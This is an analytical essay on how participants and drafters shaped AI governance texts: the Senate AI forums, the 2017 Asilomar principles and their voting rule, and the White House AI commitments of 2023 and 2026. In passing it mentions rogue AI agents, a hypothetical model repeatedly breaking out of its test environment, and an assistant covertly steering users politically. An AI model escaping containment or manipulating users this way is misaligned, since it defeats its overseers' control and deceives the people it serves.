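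The difference in union representation is much clearer. Thirteen of the first 127 forum guests came from unions, and the last two forums had one each. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce session came from unions. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted employers to have to prove that a system was safe before using it on patients, and Claude Cummings of the Communications Workers of America asked for limits on workplace surveillance and a right of appeal to a human. The TUC was making similar complaints in Britain that week.

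Schumer had 163 guests across the nine forums. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO each came twice. The balance of guests varied a lot between sessions. At the forum on national security, most of the 21 guests were former officials or came from technology and defence companies, and the others included representatives of two civil liberties groups and one union. Schumer mentioned China eight times in a short opening speech and put the first questions to Schmidt. Many of the company guests asked the government to make "big bets" on AI. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected that these bets would use billions of dollars of taxpayers' money. The guests spent little time on the risks of military AI.

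Fewer senators attended the more balanced forums. Most of the Senate heard Zuckerberg and Musk, but apart from the hosts, two senators attended at least part of the forum on catastrophic risks and five attended the one on national security. If the aim was to educate the Senate, the average over the nine forums makes the series look more balanced than it was for most senators, who attended the forum with the most executives. The uneven attendance matters less for the policy document that followed, because the hosts wrote it.

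### From the forums to the roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which lists the nine forums and has a section matching each one after the first, from innovation and the workforce to national security. Most of the subjects were already on the list that Schumer announced in June 2023, before any guest had spoken. This favours the view that hosts choose the subjects and then find people to talk about them, as when many unions attended the forum on work because Schumer had decided to hold one.

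The guests had a better chance to influence what the roadmap said about each subject. The roadmap's best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. Companies at the innovation forum had focused on research funding, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of CDT, thought the idea appealed to Schumer. But the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had proposed it in 2021 under its chairman, Eric Schmidt. In Kingdon's terms, it was an existing solution waiting for an opportunity, and Schmidt attended two of the meetings. Academics also tend to favour research funding, so the proposal would have had few likely opponents whoever was invited.

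Civil society groups, including AI Now, responded the same month with a shadow report called *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They objected that the senators had offered the industry a lot of public money but had given the public very few enforceable rules. They wanted binding law on matters such as discrimination, workers' rights and the market power of the largest companies.

Critics objected partly to missing subjects, since the senators had never held a forum on market power, but mostly to the remedies. The roadmap has sections on work, privacy and elections, and in it the senators supported a federal privacy law, which guests from both industry and civil society had asked for at the privacy forum. Yet where the critics wanted Congress to forbid or require something, the senators often encouraged committees to consider it. Unlike at Bletchley, a broader guest list seems to have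 come with a broader list of topics, but it did not produce the firm rules that many of the added guests wanted. Two years later, in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still asking for such legislation.

### What a count of guests can show

Counting the invitees shows which groups were absent. No union was on the Bletchley Park list, for example, which is clear even without knowing what happened at the meeting. A count can also correct exaggerations by either side, such as Schumer's claim that the first Senate forum was balanced or the fear that civil society would have no representatives at Bletchley Park.

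The number of companies at a meeting is a poor guide to whether extinction will get too much attention there or too little. Abigail Burke of the Open Rights Group told Byline Times that technology companies had an interest in moving the discussion to theoretical future risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worries about those risks, had the opposite complaint after the Senate's forum on catastrophic risks. Schumer had asked each guest for their probability of doom, and Russell said that those who answered zero were almost all people with a financial interest in AI. Both Burke and Russell may have been right about the companies they had in mind.

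An attendee's affiliation can also be a poor guide to their views. Margaret Mitchell attended the forum on high-impact uses as a researcher at Hugging Face, an AI company, and argued that Congress should protect individuals because corporations could look after themselves. A count by employer would group Mitchell with Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, who attended the same session.

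Speaking time can be unequal even when the numbers are equal. That session had 16 guests and lasted two hours, which would give each guest seven and a half minutes. Several people told Miller that Ton-That got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, who wanted to talk about discrimination by banks, said there wasn't enough time to raise her hand again.

The two meetings that came closest to covering the same subject with different guests were Teo's Bletchley roundtable on loss of control and the Senate's forum on catastrophic risks, held five weeks apart. At Bletchley, participants thought that nobody could yet rule out an existential threat, and they discussed restrictions and even a pause. At the Senate forum, where the guests included the venture capitalist Martin Casado and the investor and computer scientist Andrew Ng, Russell thought that people spent too much time denying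 the risk and too little on solutions. The difference seems to reflect who was invited, but the British summary does not name the roundtable's participants, so it is impossible to say which guests were responsible.

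## How the 2017 Asilomar principles were written

Guests at the January 2017 Asilomar conference worked on the text of the principles, whereas at Bletchley Park governments finished the declaration before most guests arrived. The Asilomar guests give different accounts of how much they contributed. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), the executive director of a Cambridge research institute said its people "helped develop and agree" the principles. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander, who also attended, recalled a lunch session at which "a bunch of geniuses" debated a list made up mostly of "generic platitudes".

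FLI wrote the first list of principles and controlled each later version, while the guests suggested changes and had a strong veto. The process seems to lie between the guests writing the principles and only approving a list that FLI had prepared. The text would be good evidence of what a mixed group of experts believed if the guests had written it, but better evidence of FLI's views and of what the guests were willing to let pass if they had only approved it.

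### Who attended

The conference ran from the evening of 5 January to lunchtime on 8 January. FLI's event page, Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), names 156 people and labels one more face in the group photograph with a question mark. Two others, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, are on the programme but not in the lists of names, so the total was probably between 157 and 159. Most accounts give a lower figure, perhaps because they leave out FLI's staff.

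The lists don't give affiliations, but the programme mostly does. It names 51 speakers and panellists for the main conference. Eighteen (35%) worked for companies, counting four who also had a university or non-profit post and two from OpenAI, then a non-profit. Eight of the 18 worked for Google or its laboratory DeepMind. Another 22 were academics. The remaining 11 included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and officials from a UN institute and a US intelligence research agency, but nobody on the programme came from a trade union.

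Industry's share of the speakers, 35%, may not match its share of all guests, but it is close to its share of the later Senate forums. Meredith Whittaker, one of the six critics of AI whom Blue and Hogan describe as absent, is in the group photograph, as is Andrew Maynard, who criticised the principles in the Guardian a month later.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who attended, recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) that the guests included people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers and futurists. Soon after he arrived, a stranger sat down at his table and asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen, meaning the point at which AI systems start rapidly building better ones. The academics disliked this kind of speculation because earlier researchers had promised too much and given the field a bad name. Conitzer is remembering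 an event from almost ten years before, and his categories leave out the economists and lawyers, but they show a division that a count of affiliations would miss.

Alexander shared a car from the airport with the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, a UN chemical weapons inspector and two computer science professors. Most of the guests were American or European, and Alexander wrote that they realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

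The guests had an informal confidentiality agreement, which the organisers called a "FrieNDA". Much like the Chatham House Rule, it discouraged people from reporting who had said what, although FLI published the guests' names and posted talks when the speakers agreed. Outsiders can therefore watch most of the talks but can't follow the arguments over wording.

### From the first list to the final survey

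The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They first reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They then reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for places where the views overlapped or could be simplified.

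Much of the content therefore came from neither the organisers nor the guests. The ethicist Patrick Lin saw this as a strength. Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already published proposals, and in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) Lin called FLI's list "something like a meta-analysis" of them. But whoever combines reports also decides which ones to include and what counts as an overlap. A concern that appears in only one report can easily drop out before any guest sees the list.

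FLI surveyed the guests before the conference, asking for improvements and additional principles. It says it used the answers to produce a "significantly revised" list for the meeting. The survey was probably the guests' best chance to change the subjects covered, since they could suggest something new without persuading a table of strangers. The organisers still decided what to do with each suggestion.

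At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list. The programme shows a two-hour breakout session after lunch on both Friday and Saturday. If the groups spent all four hours on the 23 principles that were adopted, they had a little over ten minutes for each. They had less if they also discussed rejected principles or other topics.

At Alexander's table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, encouraged debate, and led the group to what seemed in hindsight "the obviously correct answer". According to Alexander's girlfriend, other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Gizmodo also reported that discussions were often contentious. A moderator who leads a group to agreement has some control over what it agrees on.

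FLI says the groups produced several new principles, better versions of existing ones and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the guests on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

It is hard to tell how much of the first list survived. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist on the scientific organising committee, remembered the lunchtime discussions as fairly easy. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), he says that most principles "sounded very reasonable" and that the guests modified some. If his table was typical, the guests edited more than they wrote. The Cambridge institute's claim that its people helped develop the principles is consistent with this, but the institute is not fully independent of FLI, because Jaan Tallinn co-founded both and was one of the conference's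 sponsors.

The guests in 2017 had more chance to change the text than the biologists had in 1975. They could comment on a list before they arrived and could also propose alternative wording, while the biologists had a single morning with a finished statement. But the biologists voted at the meeting, where everyone could follow the result, whereas in 2017 the organisers ran a survey and announced which principles had passed.

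### What FLI left out of its account

FLI's account doesn't give the vote on any principle, the number of guests who answered either survey, or the principles that failed. Neither do the event page, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), or the page FLI set up for comments afterwards. None of these sources reproduces the first list of principles or the revised one. The confidentiality agreement doesn't explain these omissions, since a tally would not have revealed how any individual voted. FLI may not have thought that anyone would want a tally.

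The response rate matters because FLI describes the threshold as 90% of conference participants. If all 157 people on the event page could vote, a principle needed 142 supporters. But if only 100 of them responded to the survey and FLI counted percentages of respondents, a principle could pass with 90 supporters, or 57% of the people at the conference.

It is also unclear how competing versions were handled. If guests had to choose between two versions, a 60 to 40 split would have eliminated both, even if everybody liked the underlying idea. If they could approve as many as they liked, both versions might have passed, and someone, probably the organisers, would have had to pick one.

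A list of failed principles would be even more useful, because it would show where the experts disagreed. Alexander thought the conference had been very good at convincing everyone that everyone else valued AI safety research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Readers could use the votes to distinguish principles that nearly all the guests supported from those that only just passed.

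### How the 90% rule worked

If 100 people vote, a principle needs 90 votes to pass, so any 11 of them can block it by voting against it.

This makes a few invitations very important. If the organiser replaces one of the 11 opponents with a supporter, the veto disappears. Adding one opponent can likewise create a veto, but adding a supporter has much less effect. To outvote the 11 opponents without replacing any, the organiser would have to invite ten more supporters and win with 99 votes out of 110.

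With 157 voters, it would have taken 16 people to block a principle. The event page lists nine local organisers and seven members of the scientific organising committee. One person was in both groups and another is not listed as present, so 14 organisers attended. Voting together, they would have been two votes short of a veto. They had little need for a veto because they could leave a principle off the survey, but they had no comparable way to get a principle adopted.

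The requirement that 90% of the guests support each principle limited what FLI could include. Alexander reports that the guests included many prestigious AI researchers who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence. If 16 of them opposed a principle, FLI needed at least 144 supporters to pass it. A statement that superintelligence was coming soon would almost certainly have failed, and the list contains no such statement. The Importance principle says that advanced AI "could" profoundly change life on Earth, and the Common Good principle says how people should develop superintelligence, without saying that they will. Blue and Hogan argue that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent. FLI may have believed this, but the principles the guests approved don't state it.

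The rule did much less to limit what the list emphasised. Guests voted on the principles one at a time, and FLI's account mentions no vote on how many of the 23 should be about long-term issues (five are) or on which mattered most. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that some proposals seemed much more important than others, and that the final set did not reflect his priorities. A guest who thought that unemployment mattered a hundred times more than self-improving AI could vote yes to both, but could not record that difference in the vote.

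Even when each principle has 90% support, fewer people may also support the list as a whole. With 100 voters, each principle can pass with 10 objections, so 23 principles can pass with 230, or more than two per person if spread evenly. In theory, then, the guests could have approved every principle without any one guest agreeing with all of them. Support for the full list was probably much higher than that, since the same few people may have objected repeatedly, but the 90% rule doesn't guarantee it.

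### Why vague sentences passed more easily

Conitzer's three groups (industry, academics and futurists) each probably made up more than a tenth of the conference, so any one of them could have blocked a sentence if its members had voted together. A sentence that specified who had to do what, and at whose expense, was likely to upset one of the groups, while a vaguer one could pass if each group read it in its own way.

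The Safety principle says that AI systems should be safe and secure, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The last four words allow a company researcher who thinks that nobody can verify a large neural network to vote for the principle and go on working exactly as before. Without them, that researcher would have to vote against it. FLI doesn't explain in its account how the words got there, and they may have been in the first draft, but a 90% threshold gives people a strong reason to add or keep them.

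FLI's Anthony Aguirre defended this kind of wording. Under the first principle, research should aim for "beneficial intelligence", and Aguirre told Gizmodo he hoped people would "interpret it in many ways", as long as developers thought about benefit at all. Such wording is reasonable for a text meant to start a conversation, and FLI described the principles as material for discussion and "aspirational goals". But it makes the 90% less impressive. Lin pointed out that it is rare to benefit everybody, so "beneficial" could mean helping most people at the expense of a few. Guests who would have disagreed strongly about that tradeoff could all support the word.

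Some guests wanted the text to be more general. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017) that there were too many principles and several applied to any science. Walsh preferred a few simple ones, which would be more likely to still make sense in 50 or 100 years.

A more recent meeting at the same place avoided the problem by not holding a vote. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met there to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. According to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), the conference secretariat adopted seven principles itself, "on the basis of deliberations" among the guests. All seven use the word "must", compared with only three of the 23 principles from 2017. One requires decisions on using nuclear weapons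 to remain under meaningful human control. The subject in 2026 was narrower, which also makes firm language easier. But readers can't tell from the text how many of the experts agreed with it.

### Capability Caution and four other principles

The Capability Caution principle states that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". At least 90% of participants agreed to this principle, including its premise that there was no consensus.

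Three signatories interpreted this principle differently. Selman thought it meant that researchers should assume neither that superhuman AI was impossible nor that they would reach it. Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a computer security laboratory at the University of Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where the default is to plan for the worst case, and concluded that people should assume AI would become as capable as possible. Weld agreed with the principle as a scientist but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that it bothered him. It seemed to him to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, when he was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people.

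Weld reads more into the principle than its wording supports, since it gives no date and mentions no danger. But he had noticed a real imbalance. Although the principle looks like a neutral statement of ignorance, it contains a warning for people who think AI will reach a limit and none for people who think it will not.

The sentence's advice to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on AI has turned out well. Conitzer writes that by 2026 it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI would remain unable to do for long. A guest who had made such assumptions in 2017 would have been wrong about a great deal. But this doesn't show that those who voted for the sentence expected any of it.

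Under the Risks principle, planning for AI's dangers, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be commensurate with their expected impact. Weld endorsed it and asked how he could disagree, but was uneasy because he thought it implied that AI had a significant chance of threatening humanity's existence. Lin had difficulty with the word "commensurate". He imagined a danger that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of only 0.000001%. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll is 75 deaths, which would justify a modest effort. Someone who also counts ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future gets 100 million expected deaths and would want an enormous effort. People who count either way can support the principle, because it doesn't specify whose deaths count.

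The guests agreed that an "arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Weld hoped it would be, but thought the principle had no "operational form". Each side in a race can say that the other is racing while it is only making its own weapons more accurate. In the principle, the guests didn't ask for a treaty or ask any developer to refuse military work. Walsh thought a race had already begun but supported the principle anyway. Selman thought its main value was in getting countries to discuss the subject.

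The Value Alignment principle requires the goals and behaviour of "highly autonomous" systems to match human values. Walsh wanted to delete "highly", since even a simple system can do harm, and cited software that recommended harsher treatment for black defendants in American courts. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padua also wanted a broader principle, to cover systems where a person makes the final decision. She did not get the wording she preferred, even though she was on the scientific organising committee. Nobody has explained why the narrower version was adopted. It may have been the only one on the survey, or a broader one may have fallen short of 90% support.

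Under another principle, AI systems designed to improve themselves repeatedly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Such systems were a distant prospect in 2017, and guests could approve the principle without deciding which measures would count as strict. Conitzer describes a group that tried to be specific at an event held by the non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026. The organisers asked his working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improving AI. One person could not imagine a reasonable list and left. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from fixing ordinary security flaws to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they had different futures in mind. The 2017 guests very likely also had different futures in mind, which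 a vote on "strict" measures would not have revealed.

These interviews warrant some caution as evidence because FLI chose whom to interview, and everyone quoted here had signed the principles. Critics who refused to sign may have had stronger objections. FLI deserves credit for publishing the complaints and for including Weld's doubts about Capability Caution in its own account of the process. Weld also said he had wanted to make a point about narrow AI systems at the conference but "never really found the right time".

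### Hibbard's missing principle

Bill Hibbard, who had written papers on AI safety, attended FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico by invitation but was not invited to the 2017 conference. Three weeks after that conference, he published *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), which argues that the principles' two demands for transparency are "much too narrow". One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and the other concerns AI in judicial decisions.

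Hibbard wanted everyone to know what each advanced AI system is for and how it works. Suppose a company's talking assistant gradually moves millions of users towards a political party. No court is involved, and no user can point to an injury, so neither of the two principles clearly applies. Hibbard thought that people would not notice such influence unless the company had to disclose it. Without disclosure, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the other principles fairly, including several that depend on contested ideas such as human values and a healthy society.

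Hibbard considered two objections to disclosure. The first was that it might help criminals to build dangerous AI, but he argued that algorithms were not the scarce resource. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu and a guest at Asilomar, who had said that data, not algorithms, protected a company from competitors. The second was that companies and armies might lose an advantage, and here Hibbard simply thought that the stakes were high enough to justify the loss. His second answer is weaker than his first, because a company that expects to lose an advantage is unlikely to agree that the loss is worth it.

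Hibbard and his colleagues David Hanson and Ben Goertzel had already argued publicly for this kind of transparency. Hibbard wrote that if FLI had invited any of them, they could have advocated a strong principle. Such a principle would probably still have failed. If companies supplied 35% of all the guests, as they did of the speakers, about 55 guests came from companies, and fewer than a third of them could have blocked it. Adding three supporters to the 157 voters would have raised the number of opponents needed to block it from 16 to 17.

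They might have achieved more by arguing than by voting. Someone at a breakout table could have put a transparency principle on the final survey, perhaps with a phrase like "where feasible" to make it acceptable to the companies. A guest may also have proposed one that the others voted down. Without a list of the principles that failed, Hibbard could not know whether the experts had rejected his idea or never considered it.

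### The signatures that came later

Once the text was public, anyone could sign it. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January 2017, according to the Cambridge institute, and the Future of Life Institute's page now lists 5,720 signatures. An earlier count there listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about a third of the signatories at that point worked in the field.

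These signatures measure something different from the vote. Guests account for less than 3% of them, even if every guest signed. The survey asked about each version of each principle separately, while people deciding whether to sign could only accept or reject all 23 as written. Weld signed although he was "a little bit torn", because he agreed with the spirit of the list and thought it important to move forward. Hibbard refused because he decided that signing would mean accepting the omission.

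The Future of Life Institute invited comments on the principles. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* asks people to be civil and stay on topic, and links to articles and interviews about individual principles, but it describes no procedure for amending the list. Walsh had compared the list to the US Constitution, which has been amended a number of times, and called it "always a work in progress". The published list still has 23 principles, and the Value Alignment principle still applies only to "highly autonomous" systems.

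## What AI companies agreed at the White House in 2023 and 2026

The main guests at the White House in 2023 and 2026 ran companies that would have to follow any agreement, unlike most of those who voted on the 2017 Asilomar principles. They met officials with no one else in the room. Either side could control the text of such an agreement. Officials can threaten a law if the companies promise too little, while the companies know more about the technology and can refuse to sign a voluntary commitment until they like the wording.

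Who writes the commitments matters to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that writes its own can leave out whatever would burden it most. White House officials ran the process in 2023, while in 2026 the head of one of the companies reportedly wrote the draft.

### The promises of July 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. President Biden dropped in. Harris told the executives that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products.

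Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to red-team their models before release, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to look for dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would develop watermarks or similar methods to show when audio or images came from AI. The other three commitments were to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

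The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else already released. A company could therefore keep all of those promises without doing anything about the products it was selling at the time.

OpenAI described the process that summer as one "coordinated by the White House". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the text as the work of a private-sector company in its entry *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Both descriptions are reasonable, since officials ran the negotiation and the text needed the companies' agreement. The White House published the finished text without the drafts, so outsiders can't tell which side proposed or weakened a particular sentence. Officials also consulted 20 other governments, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July,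 but only the companies had to agree to the wording.

The promises are some evidence that the companies didn't give up much. OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that more than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 before its release, so the first promise described something it already did. This fits the former congressional staffer's suspicion that large companies like rules that require what they already do. But it doesn't show that the companies wrote the text. Officials who wanted seven signatures in eleven weeks would also have looked for things the companies were willing to do, and a promise that requires nothing new of the most careful company can still improve what the others do.

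Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Low scores on this measure may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. But the public can't tell whether a company is hiding good security or has none, and the 2023 commitments didn't assign anyone to check.

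### What the executive order took from them

According to AGORA, the administration also said in the July announcement that it was developing an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, but Congress did not pass a law that made the commitments legally binding.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Its reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that probably no released model had reached. Companies planning or training such a model had to tell the government, describe how they protected its weights, and hand over their red-team test results.

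These duties resemble the July promises on testing, weights and sharing information with governments. However, the order required companies only to report the results of tests they ran, not to run them. For the promise on labelling AI content, the order directed the Commerce Department to study watermarking and other methods. The promise to publish reports on each model changed the most, because under the order the new information went to the government and not to the public.

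President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require regular reporting but had not finished it. A president can require companies to report information without waiting for Congress, but the next president can end that requirement just as quickly. The companies had said in 2023 that they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force, so on paper the promises outlived the order.

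### The lunch of 29 September 2026

The second agreement followed several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, went rogue. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Trump called the warnings "hoaxes", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such talk irresponsible.

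On 29 September the president hosted a lunch for the industry. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, names eight executives who attended: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, were also there. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left.

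Trump and six of the eight executives signed a one-page text. Nadella and Bezos did not, although Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the first signatories both times. Trump posted the text as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

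webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries a long account of the terms by the Indian news agency ANI. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it does what its developers intend, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in ways nobody intended.
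2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company, which makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third and fourth layers go further than the 2023 text, which promised outside testing of models but no outside check on the company's own controls. If a company's safety team finds that a model keeps breaking out of its test environment and managers ignore the finding, the auditor and the board committee give the team two more chances to be heard. On paper, this is an improvement, especially at a company where one executive can overrule everyone else.

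An audit's value depends on the auditor, and each company picks its own. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the pact names no auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for the profession, because auditors who do the work properly could otherwise lose business to those who don't. Auditors would themselves benefit from such rules, but the argument is sound, because a company that can choose between a strict auditor and a lenient one has a reason to hire the lenient one. The terms ANI reported also don't require anyone to publish an audit, so the public might never learn which kind of auditor a company hired.

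Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him telling reporters that "the biggest people in the world signed that". Unlike most constitutions, the text does not set out who can enforce it. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. Neither plan appears among the terms that ANI reported.

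Companies can sometimes face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might well count as deception if a company told the public that an independent auditor checks its models when none does. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word used in the accord.

### Who wrote the accord

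The fullest account of the drafting comes from Semafor and Politico, which both relied on unnamed sources. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the Semafor article, reports that the idea began at the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) summarises the rest of that article and Politico's report. Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson at the dinner, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the next meeting with Trump, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang helped win support for it among the guests.

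Semafor had one main source and two others who confirmed the story. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect of the accord. Two of the five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Some of these people may have spoken to both organisations, so there could be fewer than eight independent sources. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

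Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, according to Basu. This is compatible with the other account, because a president can persuade companies to sign a text that one of them wrote. Without the drafts, it is impossible to say how much the officials changed. They might have corrected a few words or added a whole layer of auditing.

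The accord's wording gives some support to the reports about Zuckerberg. Its opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to Kinnard, Huang and Zuckerberg had been making this point for weeks while playing down fears of runaway AI. Amodei and Altman wanted heavier government regulation and a slower pace. The accord contains no slowdown, and on regulation it goes no further than saying that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

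The accord includes outside audits, which gave Amodei's side some of what it wanted. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* notes that Amodei had asked companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Zuckerberg may have included the audits to attract Anthropic's signature, or everyone in the negotiations may already have thought audits were sensible.

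Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion", which suggests that Anthropic did not regard the four layers as that mechanism. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings just after they had all agreed to sign. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. The executives then went outside and stood around the president as a united industry, although they agreed on less than their signatures suggested.

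Control of the draft seems to have mattered here, as it ordinarily does, because whoever writes the first draft can get others to sign without forcing them, as long as they prefer the draft to nothing. Amodei could sign a text that was milder than he wanted or stay out of an agreement that the president and most of his competitors were about to celebrate. To get a stricter text, he would have had to persuade the others at short notice. Nobody forced him to sign, since guests could leave without signing, as Nadella and Bezos did.

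### The two texts compared

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | White House officials and the companies; no drafts published | Reportedly Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Jensen Huang and officials |
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six companies and the president |
| Specific duties | Eight promises, including red-teaming, protection of weights, watermarks and public reports | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
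| Deadline | None, though the companies said they would begin immediately | None |
| Verification | Outside testing of models and public reports, but nobody to check that companies kept the promises | An auditor or evaluator that each company chooses, reporting to its board |
| Penalty | None | None |

Neither text is clearly stronger overall. The 2023 commitments cover what the public should be able to see in more detail, and the 2026 accord covers how a company should supervise itself in more detail. The difference in strength is smaller than one might expect if officials get strict terms and companies write weak ones. Although the White House ran the 2023 process, it did not get a deadline or a penalty either.

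The bigger difference is that officials in 2023 presented the promises as a step towards an executive order and a law, while in 2026 the president said on the day of the signing that the government would not restrict AI. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would keep to self-regulation.

### Regular company meetings and antitrust law

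The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models improve, according to webindia123. This may turn out to be the most important part of the accord, because it has the companies decide in recurring closed meetings what the four rather general layers require. The accord doesn't mention anyone else attending.

The meetings also carry a legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually agree on a common way to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. If they agreed not to train larger models before 2028, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output, similar to oil companies agreeing to pump less.

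A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not overrule it. Privately arranging the slowdown that Amodei called for would therefore be riskier for the companies than agreeing on a set of shared tests. A company that dislikes the idea of a slowdown can also use antitrust law as an excuse not to discuss one.

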